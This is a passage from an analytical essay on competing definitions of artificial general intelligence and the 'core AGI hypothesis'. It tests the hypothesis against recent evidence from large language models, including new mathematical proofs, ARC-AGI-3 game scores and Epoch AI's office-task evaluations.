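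| Behaviour | How people act | The Turing test, ChatGPT | It must act as if it had them |
| Capability | The ability to solve problems that only people could solve | Watson, the Go program AlphaGo | Only if they help with the problem |
| Function | Abilities such as memory, reasoning and planning | Soar | Only if emotion is one of the functions |
| Principle | A general rule of rationality | AIXI, NARS | Only if the rule leads to them |

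Two researchers could therefore give opposite answers about feelings, or about symbols, and both be right about their own projects. A researcher who wants to copy the brain has to ask whether the brain contains symbols, while one who wants a program to win at Go only needs to know whether symbols help.

Wang (2022) observes in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* that people evaluate projects that aim at functions by checking a system against a list of desired features, and that they don't agree on the features. A researcher with a different aim has no particular reason to accept such a list.

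Even the ranking of two systems can depend on the researcher's target. Wang writes *S*(*t*) for a system's problem-solving score at time *t*, and *S*′(*t*) for the rate at which it changes. If one system scores 90 out of 100 all year and another rises steadily from 20 to 60, someone interested in capability will prefer the first. Wang will accept the same facts but call the second more intelligent, because its rate is 40 points a year and the other's is zero. Wang also suggests that *S*′ stays roughly constant in a truly adaptive system, but this can't be literally true of a test with a maximum score. At 40 points a year, the improving system would reach 100 after two years and could rise no further.

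Wang concludes that it makes no sense to ask which of two systems is more intelligent if their builders had very different understandings of intelligence. This seems too strong, because people can still compare the systems by any one standard if they say which, and Wang accepts comparisons of skill at a specific application. The five targets also don't explain every dispute. Wang and Hutter both aim at a principle but disagree about whether scarcity belongs in it.

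### Whether the lists contain value judgements

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think the choice between such targets is partly political and ethical. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates. "Healthy" is also a thick concept, because it describes a person's condition and implies that the condition is good. They argue that anyone who decides what falls under such a concept builds values into the decision.

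They find such values in most definitions of AGI. Nilsson's employment test gives special weight to paid work. The coffee test requires a body, while other frameworks leave out physical tasks, and either choice favours some kinds of machine over others. The emphasis on generality makes the person who is good at everything the ideal, although people differ a lot in how versatile they are. Most accounts also treat intelligence as a property of individuals. The roadmap's C4, for instance, mentions other agents only because they affect how well the agent performs. A list of requirements for a ship's crew would include ways to share knowledge and settle disagreements, which R0–R11 lack.

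Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also criticise the roadmap for its assumption that the goal is worth achieving, which people with other values might dispute. The assumption remains even though Adams and colleagues presented their requirements as merely a convenient starting point for discussion and collaboration.

A defender can reply that choosing a goal is different from finding out what the goal requires. Whether anyone should build a robot to fetch parcels depends on values, but those values don't determine whether the robot can find the parcel without carrying information from the lamp to the junction. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves make the related point in a footnote that whether human-like results require human-like processes is an empirical question, so a definition of AGI shouldn't settle it in advance.

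This reply works for Laird and Wray's requirements, which are hypotheses about what human-level intelligence needs and could turn out to be false. It doesn't justify choosing human-level intelligence as the goal. It also works less well for Goertzel's list, which includes traits because people associate them with intelligence, and somebody has to decide whose associations count.

A list can also influence which hypotheses researchers test. If Chella and Manzotti were right that general intelligence requires consciousness, a field that had left consciousness off its list would be slow to find out. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite one researcher who said that, as far as he knew, nobody had offered a grant in 2023 for studying consciousness in AI.

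## The core hypothesis: general and narrow AI differ in kind

The AGI researchers disagreed about symbols, modules and emotion, but most believed that their work differed fundamentally from the rest of AI. In 2014 Goertzel named this belief the core AGI hypothesis. He wrote in 2023 that he and many others had discussed the idea long before he named it, and that most researchers around the AGI conferences had worked under some version of it since 2006.

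The core hypothesis is that creating and studying general AI systems is "at bottom qualitatively different" from creating and studying narrow ones. A general system has "sufficiently broad" scope, for example human-level or greater, and a strong ability to generalise, while a narrow system has much narrower scope and generalises less well.

### The terms of the hypothesis

Scope is the range of tasks and settings in which a system does well. Generalisation is how far it can carry what it has learned beyond them. They often go together, but they don't have to:

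| | Weak generalisation | Strong generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Deep Blue | A program that plays only board games, but learns any new one from a few matches |
| Broad scope | The Kludge AI, a bundle of narrow programs | A person |

The hypothesis contrasts Deep Blue with the person. It implies nothing about the other two, so building one of them by ordinary methods would not refute it.

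The hypothesis also leaves out everything between narrow and general AI. Goertzel gave no figure for "sufficiently broad" and mentioned the human level only as an example. If somebody built a fairly general system by ordinary methods, a defender could always reply that its scope was not broad enough. Requiring human-level scope would rule out this reply, but the hypothesis would then not cover Voss's animal-level prototype, which has a chapter in the field's founding book.

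"Qualitatively different" can mean two things. Most people would say steam differs in kind from water because it behaves so differently, even though turning water into steam takes only more heat. A stricter reader would keep the phrase for cases where more of the same is never enough, such as turning water into wine, which no amount of heating can do.

"Creation and study" refers to what researchers do, not to the machines they produce. Voss planned to test his prototype on three tasks in a simulated world: watching security monitors for anything abnormal, naming objects on request, and finding its way through a maze. He admitted that earlier programs had done all of this many times. He thought his system would be new in doing it without task-specific programming, a difference that might be invisible to someone who watched only the results.

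Wang and Goertzel held that general-purpose AI and mainstream AI share some problems, but that each also has problems of its own. How to divide attention among unrelated tasks is a plausible example for general-purpose AI, since it hardly arises for a program with one task. They accepted that AGI projects share many techniques with conventional ones, but thought that researchers conceive, carry out and evaluate AGI projects differently.

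### Three claims in one

People who accept the hypothesis may be making any of these claims:

- Kinds: general systems are a different kind of thing from narrow ones.
- Methods: building general systems calls for different methods.
- Accumulation: solving narrow problems one by one will not add up to general intelligence.

AGI researchers tended to hold all three claims, though each can be true while the other two are false. According to Wang and Goertzel, most believed that simply bundling special-purpose systems would not produce a general-purpose one, and that a general-purpose system needed a different process of design and development.

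A difference in kind can come from gradual accumulation. Suppose an island has many villages and no roads, and workers build one road at a time, always in the same way. At first people can reach only a neighbouring village or two, but eventually they can drive between almost any two villages. The connected island is a different kind of place from one with scattered stretches of road, even though the workers only built more roads by the same method. If abilities are like villages, and the links through which one ability helps another are like roads, general intelligence might arise in the same way.

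Voss came close to holding only the claim about methods. He placed generality on a continuum and expected research on specific domains to converge with AGI eventually, but he thought this would be a long and inefficient process without deliberate guidance. He therefore considered different methods much better, though perhaps not strictly necessary. He listed a dozen ways his project differed from most AI work, such as learning through constant interaction instead of from prepared batches of data.

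The claim about accumulation could also be true on its own. Suppose developers train a separate neural network on each of a hundred games and find no way to combine them into a good player of new games. They then use the same procedure to train one larger network on all hundred games, and it gets gradually better at new games as they add more games to its training. The separate networks did not combine into a general player, but the method was the same and the improvement was only one of degree.

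### Arguments from the design of whole systems

The main argument from 2007 is Goertzel and Pennachin's claim that an ability often needs a different design when it is part of a whole mind. Their chapter on Novamente gives the example of existing language programs, which they thought were commonly weak at using knowledge of meaning and context to analyze grammar.

The sentence "Anna saw the man with the telescope" has two readings. A stand-alone parser can find both and estimate which is more common, while a parser inside a larger system could also check whether Anna owns a telescope. To do so, it must share a format with the system's memory and query that memory partway through the analysis, which the designer of a stand-alone parser has no reason to provide for. The Novamente team planned to analyse grammar by a logical process that would draw on the system's existing knowledge, but had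 not yet connected the two when the chapter was written.

The same chapter distinguishes loose integration, in which separate programs pass finished results to each other, from tight integration, in which the programs work on the same store of knowledge at the same time and adjust one another's settings. Goertzel and Pennachin thought only tight integration could produce real AGI, although it is harder to design, test and tune.

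Pennachin and Goertzel also gave the example of Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of what depends on what, with probabilities attached. They wrote that these networks had succeeded in many narrow domains but need a reasonably accurate model of the domain, which is very hard to learn from data. There are 25 possible diagrams for three variables and about 4 × 10¹⁸ for ten. In a narrow application, a doctor who knows a disease well can draw a sensible diagram of ten variables in an afternoon, but a system that has to cope with unfamiliar domains has no such expert to ask, so it needs some other way to find the right diagram.

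Both examples support the claim about methods. They give weaker support to the claim about accumulation, because Goertzel and Pennachin took roughly two thirds of Novamente's design from existing narrow AI. They had to rework most of what they borrowed, but the ideas still came from narrow research. Novamente also never showed that tight integration succeeds where loose integration fails. Its designers estimated that the software would take another one to two years to complete and that a period of teaching would then turn it into an autonomous AGI, but it never became one.

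### Who does the reprogramming

The best-known sign of a narrow system was that people had to reprogram it whenever its task changed even slightly. Goertzel thought this seemed qualitatively different from the way people adapt themselves to new goals and circumstances. Voss added that a general system can learn any speciality, but that having a speciality doesn't enable a system to become general.

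This is the best of the early arguments for a difference in kind, but Novamente complicates it. Goertzel and Pennachin were already using the software to analyse genetic data, with control rules written for that purpose, and they thought this would keep it far below its maximum general intelligence. To reach real AGI, they planned to give the software general goals and let it learn its own control rules through experience. If they were right, the same program could be narrow or general depending on where its control rules came from. The important difference would then be at least as much in how people deploy and teach a system as in its code.

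### Designs that cannot grow

The idea that narrow answers may not combine into a general one predates the AGI community. Wang cites a paper by Allen Newell, *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win*, as an argument for designing a whole architecture before its parts. Newell was criticizing psychologists, who he thought were settling one small question after another without getting closer to a theory of the mind.

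Laird and Wray make an engineering version of this point when they warn that a design which meets some requirements for general intelligence may be impossible to extend to the others. Suppose a robot looks for a fact by checking everything in its memory, at a million facts per second. With 10,000 facts, the search takes a hundredth of a second, which leaves time to catch a falling cup. With 100 million facts, it takes 100 seconds. The robot now knows more but can't react quickly, and fixing this requires reorganising its memory rather than adding another part.

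The warning applies to AGI projects as well as narrow programs, however. Laird and Wray were addressing people who design general architectures, which can also reach a dead end. They had also posed the problem of finding tasks that exercise all the requirements together. Adams and colleagues took up that problem in their roadmap but left individual research groups to deal with the problem of extending designs. The community therefore had no shared programme for testing whether designs could be extended, the part of the warning that bears most directly on the core hypothesis.

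Voss argued more specifically that AI researchers had largely neglected technologies that an AGI needs, such as networks that change their own structure and learning that continues while a system is in use. The makers of a program that reads postcodes can train it on a fixed set of examples before they install it, so they have little reason to work on continual learning. Researchers could build successful programs like this for decades without developing essential parts of an AGI.

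Voss's argument seems right as a criticism of what AI researchers chose to study. But continual learning is itself a fairly narrow topic, and researchers could study it separately and pass on the results. Voss even described AGI as an integration of many existing AI technologies. His argument shows that researchers may have been developing the wrong parts, but not that general intelligence can't be built by combining parts developed separately.

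### The case for accumulation

Voss guessed that 80% of people working in AI did not believe in general intelligence but in a large collection of specific skills and knowledge, though he called this description a caricature. Working on specific skills was a respectable strategy. Feigenbaum (2003), a pioneer of expert systems (programs meant to match human specialists in one domain), called his own approach "divide-and-conquer". He began in 1965 with reasoning tasks that skilled people find difficult, and in certain domains the resulting programs came to rival the best human experts.

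Feigenbaum also thought that some vision programs could exceed human sight in specific situations but lacked broad knowledge of contexts and objects. If knowledge is all that is missing, people can add it gradually. They can add information about gardens to a program that already has information about kitchens, and the program need not become a different kind of system at any point.

The AGI researchers partly accepted this view. Pennachin and Goertzel agreed that solving narrow problems contributes to the larger goal "to a certain extent", but thought it contributes less than most people believed. They suggested that somebody might eventually get a brain-like AGI by piecing together Stephen Grossberg's specialised neural networks, each of which models a particular region of the brain. This would still be a way of accumulating narrow systems, but with the brain as a plan for combining them.

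Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether a project needed such a plan from the start. Mainstream researchers sometimes hoped to connect their separate solutions later, while AGI projects, as Wang and Goertzel describe them, often began with a blueprint of the whole system. The mainstream was aware of the problem of connecting separate solutions, and Ronald Brachman discussed it in his 2005 presidential address to the main American AI association. Wang and Goertzel cite the address when describing how fragmented AI had become, and Wang also lists it as the argument for developing separate functions first and joining them later.

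Alfred Spector made a bolder suggestion about combining Google's technologies, which he called the "combination hypothesis". The Kludge AI is a good reply to the idea of combining programs, but a less complete reply to his idea of adding constant feedback from people. Engineers might use the feedback to repair each program, which would just be reprogramming, or the system itself might use it to learn how to handle new kinds of problem, which would make it more than a bundle of programs. Spector's short remark is compatible with either. Muehlhauser wrote only that the Kludge AI would not "yet" have general intelligence.

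Voss raised a different objection, to the claim that general and narrow AI differ in kind. He placed adaptability on a continuum, with dogs some way below people, and believed that human thought required only modest structural improvements on what animals have. In the 2012 collection, Sam Adams and Steve Burbeck proposed a similar "ladder of intelligence". According to Wang and Goertzel's summary, Adams and Burbeck compared octopuses with people and argued that researchers should reach each rung before trying a higher one.

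If this is right, Goertzel's example of human-level scope puts the dividing line in the wrong place, since the dog already has general intelligence. But a continuum from dogs to people doesn't mean that narrow AI can become general through gradual improvement, because a chess program isn't on that continuum. A dog can't play chess at all, but it can learn its way around a new house, which a chess program couldn't do unless someone rewrote it.

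### Scores without a gap

The community's formal measures seem to be a bigger problem for the claim that general and narrow AI differ in kind. Universal intelligence, pragmatic general intelligence and breadth are all numbers that can rise by arbitrarily small amounts. Wang reports that many researchers regard intelligence as a matter of degree and think the meaningful question is how to measure a computer's intelligence, not whether AGI is possible. Goertzel restated the core hypothesis in a paper that also described the mathematical view that some finite systems are more generally intelligent than others and that the difference can be quantified.

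However, a continuous measure doesn't show that the things it measures form a continuum. Suppose a narrow agent scores 0.2 on Legg and Hutter's measure and a general agent scores 0.6. A third agent tosses a fair coin once at the start, then behaves exactly like the general agent if it lands heads and like the narrow one if it lands tails. Its expected reward in every environment is the average of theirs, so it scores 0.4. With a biased coin, it could have any score between 0.2 and 0.6. The possible scores have no gap, but no agent of this type is halfway general, because after the toss it behaves exactly like either the general agent or the narrow one.

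So the measures are compatible with a difference in kind, but they aren't evidence for one, and they give no score at which general intelligence begins. Voss argued against evolving general intelligence artificially because no known function measured it along a single continuum, so evolution would have no function to optimise. This fits awkwardly with his own view that adaptability lies on a continuum, although one can believe that a quantity varies by degrees without knowing how to measure it. Legg and Hutter published such a function five years later, but nobody can compute it.

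Goertzel and Pennachin assert a "marked distinction" between AGI and narrow AI work in their preface, but the table comparing the two in their chapter mostly describes a difference of degree. Only two of its eight characteristics, adapting flexibly over time and integrating dramatically diverse sources of data, get a plain "no" for narrow AI and a plain "yes" for AGI. Narrow AI gets "minimal" for dialogue with people and "sometimes" for the other five, which include coping with unforeseen situations. Even the two plain answers depend on how flexible the adaptation and how diverse the data have to be.

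Goertzel has since compared the concept of AGI with that of life, which biologists study successfully without a crisp definition, even though viruses are hard to classify. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks borderline cases make a distinction meaningless. But biologists can point to features that nearly all living things share and stones lack, such as cells and metabolism, while AGI researchers had no agreed equivalent. By Goertzel's own account, they pursued various more specific hypotheses about what the qualitative difference was.

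### A threshold

A continuous measure is compatible with a difference in kind if something changes abruptly at a certain point on the scale. For example, suppose the island has 1,000 villages and each new road connects two of them at random. With 250 roads, the largest group of connected villages typically has about ten members. With 400 roads it has about thirty, but with 1,000 roads it has about 800. The turning point is at around 500 roads. Physicists call such abrupt changes, including boiling, phase transitions.

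If links between abilities worked like the roads, a system could improve steadily by one measure and still become general rather suddenly. A team whose system had the equivalent of 400 roads would be most of the way to the turning point but could demonstrate little general ability. This would also help to explain why, as Goertzel concluded in 2014, measures of partial progress towards AGI remain controversial.

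Nobody in the community had evidence that abilities do work like this. Piaget's theory of child development, which Adams and colleagues used in their roadmap, comes closest to a real example. Piaget proposed four qualitatively distinct stages:

- up to about two, infants learn to perceive and move, and to search for hidden objects
- from two to six, they can represent things in memory, drawings and words, but cannot yet coordinate these representations logically
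- from six to adolescence, they master classes, categories and numbers
- from adolescence, they can reason about hypothetical events.

Other psychologists see development differently, and current theories are very diverse, according to the roadmap. But if Piaget was right, a single system can become different in kind as it develops, without anyone rebuilding it.

A threshold would support the AGI researchers' claim that general and narrow AI differ in kind, but weaken their claim that general AI needs different methods. The road builders did nothing new at the five-hundredth road, and the same flame heats a kettle through the last degree before boiling. If general intelligence lies beyond a threshold of this sort, mainstream researchers might reach it by continuing with their existing methods.

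### A change of method

Alternatively, the scale could be smooth, but the methods that work at one end fail at the other. Goertzel and Pennachin call a system fully generally intelligent for complexity *N* if it can achieve any goal of complexity *N* in any environment of complexity *N*. They thought people have this full generality only when *N* is small. For much more complex problems, such as making sense of what they see, people combine specialised abilities with their limited general ability.

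A simple calculation shows how the best method can depend on *N*. Suppose a system solves problems by trying every program of *N* bits, at a million programs per second:

| *N* | Programs to try | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 1 million | 1 second |
| 40 | about 1 trillion | 13 days |
| 60 | about 1 quintillion (10¹⁸) | 37,000 years |

Each extra bit only doubles the time, so there is no threshold. Still, anyone who needs *N* = 60 has to find another method.

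Goertzel and Pennachin saw their own task similarly. They considered full generality for small *N* a mathematical problem that existing techniques, including program search, could solve. They thought the hard part was building a system in which general methods and many specialised skills support each other on complex problems, and that contemporary mathematics would help less with this.

This reading fits the hypothesis best, since Goertzel's wording is about creation and study. It doesn't require a sharp boundary between narrow and general systems, or a special ingredient that only general ones contain. Its weakness is that the calculation rules out only one method. To establish the hypothesis, someone would have to show that the other methods of narrow AI also fail to reach broad scope and strong generalisation, which is hard to show for a method that nobody has yet developed very far.

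The obvious test is to keep improving a narrow method and see how its scope and generalisation change. If general systems differ from narrow ones only in degree, both should rise fairly steadily. If there is a threshold, both should stay low for a long time and then climb steeply. If the method is the obstacle, both should level off however much work goes into it. But a long flat stretch before a threshold looks the same as a permanent plateau. The slow progress towards general intelligence before 2014 could have been either, though the AGI researchers took it as a sign that AI needed a different approach.

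## What large language models show about the core hypothesis

Large language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, come close to providing the test that the core hypothesis needed. Their developers took a rather narrow method, predicting text, and kept improving it for years. The resulting models now write software, draft legal arguments and prove theorems. In 2015 Goertzel wrote that nobody had yet achieved abstract reasoning or complex language processing with a purely emergentist design. In 2023 he acknowledged that language models had made part of this untrue.

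### One objective, many abilities

Training starts with an enormous amount of text, divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model gets a passage up to some point and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its error is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the token that actually comes next. For example, if it gives "Nairobi" a probability of 1/8 after "The capital of Kenya is", its error is 3 bits. At a probability of 1/4, the error would be 2 bits. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make "Nairobi" more likely, and repeats the process with many other passages.

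Training doesn't specify which skills the model should acquire, but many skills reduce its prediction error. Skill in French helps it predict the rest of a translation, and skill in multiplication helps it predict what follows "37 × 24 =". People have written about nearly everything they do with their minds, so one simple objective rewards a huge range of abilities. Text prediction was an ordinary speciality for decades. Engineers used it, for instance, to help speech recognisers choose between words that sound alike.

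Prediction is only the first stage of training today. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model whose training combines prediction with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when it succeeds at a task, and with alignment work meant to make it behave as people intend.

Large language models clearly have broad scope, so the dispute is about how well they generalise. A model might be good at both contract law and organic chemistry because it is good at learning, or because it was trained on a million examples of each. Its answers to ordinary questions would look the same in both cases. The Kludge AI is also broad, but it is a bundle of separate programs, whereas a language model is a single network that acquired all its abilities in the same way.

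### Goertzel's closed scope

In September 2023 Goertzel argued that GPT-4 and its rivals were narrow AI. He thought people overlooked this because the models' range, though limited, was wider than any one person's. He suggested replacing "narrow" with "closed-scope". A closed-scope system has wide abilities but can't apply what it has learned in contexts very different from those it was trained for, and can't flexibly interpret its tasks in relation to the wider world. For a language model, the scope is some of the tasks people had demonstrated on the Internet by the time it was trained.

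Goertzel contrasted this with human history. A hundred years ago, nobody knew how to do many of the things now described on the Internet, and in fifty years it will contain things nobody can imagine today.

The contrast is unfair because it compares one model with the whole of humanity over a century. Most people never invent a new kind of task, so by this standard most people have a closed scope too. Goertzel found it harder to compare a model with one person. He thought it wasn't entirely clear how to do so with Legg and Hutter's formula, though he was sure the models were far below humanity as a whole. His verdict also varied a good deal with the definition:

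| Standard | Goertzel's verdict on the models of 2023 |
|---|---|
| Nilsson's: doing the jobs people are paid to do | With more grounding in reality and suitable equipment, a model could come quite close |
| Gardner's separate intelligences | Strong in language, mediocre to hopeless in the rest |
| Legg and Hutter's formula | Vastly below humanity as a whole |
| Wang's adaptation | Can adapt to fairly minor variations on the training data, while people adapt much better |
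| Open-ended intelligence | Falls short, since this requires a system that can revise its own design through experience |

Goertzel's main prediction was that gradual improvement of such models would not produce an AI that can do everything people can, at least with any realistic amount of computing. The prediction covered systems that use other software, as long as the language model does most of the task itself and coordinates the rest, but not future models with a radically new architecture or learning method. It therefore seems to apply to most of today's leading systems.

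He also wrote that the models made things up, were bad at telling what was real, and had a limited ability to model the world or other people's minds. They couldn't reason reliably through many steps, their work was banal, and they lacked autonomy. He listed some basic computational limitations too. He expected particular abilities to improve and said he cared more about the overall pattern, so it is fair to ask which of these weaknesses remain.

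### New proofs

The claim that large language models are weak at multi-step reasoning is clearly out of date. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In November 2026, AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI proved the late-1970s conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

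The theorem concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a table with ten rows, each combines 3,628,800 products. The determinant has a shortcut that takes around a thousand steps. The models proved that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using additions and multiplications, because the number of steps must grow faster than any fixed power of the number of rows. A computer has checked versions of both proofs.

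It is less clear whether this refutes the closed-scope argument. The proof wasn't on the Internet, because nobody had found one. But Goertzel defined the scope by tasks, and the Internet has a vast number of examples of people proving theorems. If "proving a theorem" is one task, the models stayed within their scope, but it is odd to call that scope closed when it includes most of the mathematics people have yet to discover. If every new kind of argument is a separate task, the models went beyond their scope. Either way, the argument is now much weaker for mathematics.

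Mathematics may be an especially favourable case, however. A computer can check a formal proof, so developers can let a model practise on many problems and reward it reliably. This is much harder in fields where only an experienced person can tell good work from bad.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the third test in the series Chollet began, deals more directly with unfamiliar problems. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes it as a set of turn-based games without instructions. The player must explore, work out the rules, find out what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. People can solve all of the games.

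When the test came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. The best result was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. Scores then rose very quickly:

| Model | Date | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% | – |
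| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The last row takes its standard score from Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, and its adapted score from ARC Prize's *Results*. *Results* also lists 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so the result doesn't depend on one company's model.

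The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats this as a reason to discount the higher score (a harness is the software around a model). But The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet considers such settings fair if they are available to all customers and weren't developed for this test. A person playing one of these games also remembers some unwritten thoughts between moves. The standard setup is better for comparing companies, but the adapted one seems fairer for comparing models with people.

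The detailed scores suggest that memory was the main obstacle. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup at its highest reasoning effort, but 96.7% in the adapted setup with reasoning effort set to none.

ARC Prize also compared how many actions people and the model needed. It had tested about 500 members of the public, not chosen for their skill at puzzles, and used the median among those who completed each level. In the adapted setup, Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could solve the games. Astra's notes recorded each game's rules and objects in a compact shorthand it invented as it played. So for small artificial worlds at least, Goertzel's complaint about world-modelling is out of date too.

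However, Chollet's definition counts what a system knew beforehand as well as this efficiency. Astra had trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and its developers could have had it practise on similar games. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games are small, have fixed goals, and are entirely predictable once a player knows the rules.

### Office work and research

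Results are more mixed on work that is harder to mark. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave models tasks from its own office, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project, and judged the output by the standard it applies to employees. A score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models averaged 65% in October 2026. A few weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that still none of six models, including newer ones, met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings.

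One failure in October closely resembles a weakness on Goertzel's list. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone with a better sense of what was real would have suspected the setup. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that needed judgement. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows new models, noticed a similar gap in GPT-6.2 Astra, which can solve extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants.

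The result "none on any task" makes the models look weaker than they are. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the set because a model could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops the tasks that models have mastered, models will tend to fail the rest. The standard is also an expert organisation's, which many generally intelligent people wouldn't meet either.

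AI systems still score low on a test of paid work, but they are improving fast. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare each result with a professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best system completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably when the index came out, and Claude Fable 5, an earlier version of Fable 5.2, later completed 15.8%.

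Epoch also tested whether models could invent a new way to train AI that would match a technique from a recent paper they had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This only partly supports Goertzel's complaint about creativity, because the comparison is with a single successful paper, and most human researchers who set out to match a particular success would probably fail too. Models of the same generation also found new mathematics.

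Learning from experience is central to Wang's definition. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little evidence that models improved with practice when they repeatedly played *Earthborne Rangers*, a complex board game. Newer models may do better, since the test came before GPT-6 Astra. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, write that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of their runs at the basic difficulty. But this improvement came from new versions, not from a model getting better as it played. Developers had done much of the adapting, as the engineers did with the self-driving cars in the AGI roadmap.

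### Three claims, three results

The core hypothesis can mean that general systems are different in kind from narrow ones, that they need different methods, or that narrow solutions don't add up to a general one. Evidence from language models affects each of these claims differently.

Language models have weakened the claim about methods most. Goertzel and Pennachin expected a general system to need a theory of how the mind works and a design for the whole system, with parts made to fit together. The developers of language models had no such plan. They used the same basic procedure as the makers of a postcode reader, adjusting a network to reduce its errors, and applied it to much more data. The new proofs and the ARC-AGI-3 scores show that systems made largely in this way can handle some problems that nobody had solved or prepared them for.

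Scores on *Earthborne Rangers* and in Epoch's office are still rising, whereas a method that had reached its limit should show a plateau. Epoch's best average rose from 65% to 82% within weeks. A defender of the core hypothesis could still cite both tests as evidence that models don't learn from experience and can't judge their own work. If so, those abilities may need a new method.

The claim about accumulation has held up better. Researchers did not build language models by combining narrow programs, such as translators and chess players, and the projects that did collect separate pieces of knowledge or skill, such as Cyc, never became general. But narrow research did contribute ideas. Google researchers originally designed the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all these models, for translation.

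GPT-6 Astra also partly revived the idea of the Kludge AI. In a version of ARC-AGI-3 that let the model run its own code, ARC Prize observed it writing a set of small programs for each game. For one maze game, it wrote a program for finding the way, another for combat and a third for predicting the patrols. Critics had said that narrow programs like these would never add up to general intelligence, but they may well do so when a general system writes them and chooses which ones it needs, as GPT-6 Astra did here.

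On whether general systems are a different kind of thing, the evidence is hard to read. A rise from under 1% to 62.7% in about six months looks like a threshold, and ARC Prize itself calls Astra a "step-function change". But steady progress can produce the same picture. Suppose winning a game takes ten correct conclusions in a row:

| Chance of getting each conclusion right | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
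| 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model that improved gradually from the top row to the bottom one would seem to have acquired a new ability rather suddenly. The uneven results also fit badly with a simple difference in kind. The models that proved VP ≠ VNP and those that failed Epoch's tasks come from the same companies and the same year, and it is hard to say which kind they are.

### Whether training broad models is a different kind of research

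Defenders can also reply that the hypothesis concerns "creation and study", and that training a broad model is itself a different kind of research. Someone who builds a postcode reader collects postcodes, knows what a right answer is, and can test the cases that matter. A company that trains a language model collects text on all kinds of subjects and doesn't know exactly which abilities will result, so other people have to find out afterwards, often with tests they invent for the purpose. This fits quite well with Wang and Goertzel's description of how AGI projects differ from conventional ones.

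The reply is convincing about study, because language models raise questions that nobody needed to ask about Deep Blue, such as whether it could plan an experiment. It is less convincing about creation, because the companies developed these models in small steps from ordinary machine learning, and it would be hard to say which model marked a change in the kind of research being done.

The AGI researchers used the core hypothesis to explain why mainstream AI would not reach general intelligence and why somebody had to work on whole minds instead. If training a large enough network counts as the different kind of research they said was needed, the mainstream has been doing it for years. The hypothesis then loses most of its original purpose and no longer favours designs like Novamente or NARS. Goertzel himself wrote that newer AGI enthusiasts, drawn in by the success of neural networks, tended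 to expect step-by-step improvement to lead to general intelligence.

### Who thinks AGI exists

In 2023 Goertzel thought language models could be an important part of a future AGI but not the whole of it, and he was working on OpenCog Hyperon, a design that would combine them with other methods. Evidence since then has gone against several of his specific criticisms, but his doubts about open-ended creativity and self-directed change are still reasonable.

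Michael Timothy Bennett's *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) counts a system as AGI if it adapts at least as generally as a human scientist, which includes choosing and carrying out useful experiments. Bennett argued that models which rely on sheer scale, such as GPT-4, need too many examples and therefore "struggle with novelty and always will". If that claim applies to current models, ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence against it. But Bennett could fairly say that today's models are hybrids, since he had already classed OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, as a hybrid of approximation and structured search. He also expected AGI to come from a fusion of methods.

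His complaint about energy is better supported. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity for a human brain would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game, while each of Astra's runs through the whole set cost between about $17,000 and $50,000. The price of a model covers more than electricity, but the other costs hardly explain the whole difference.

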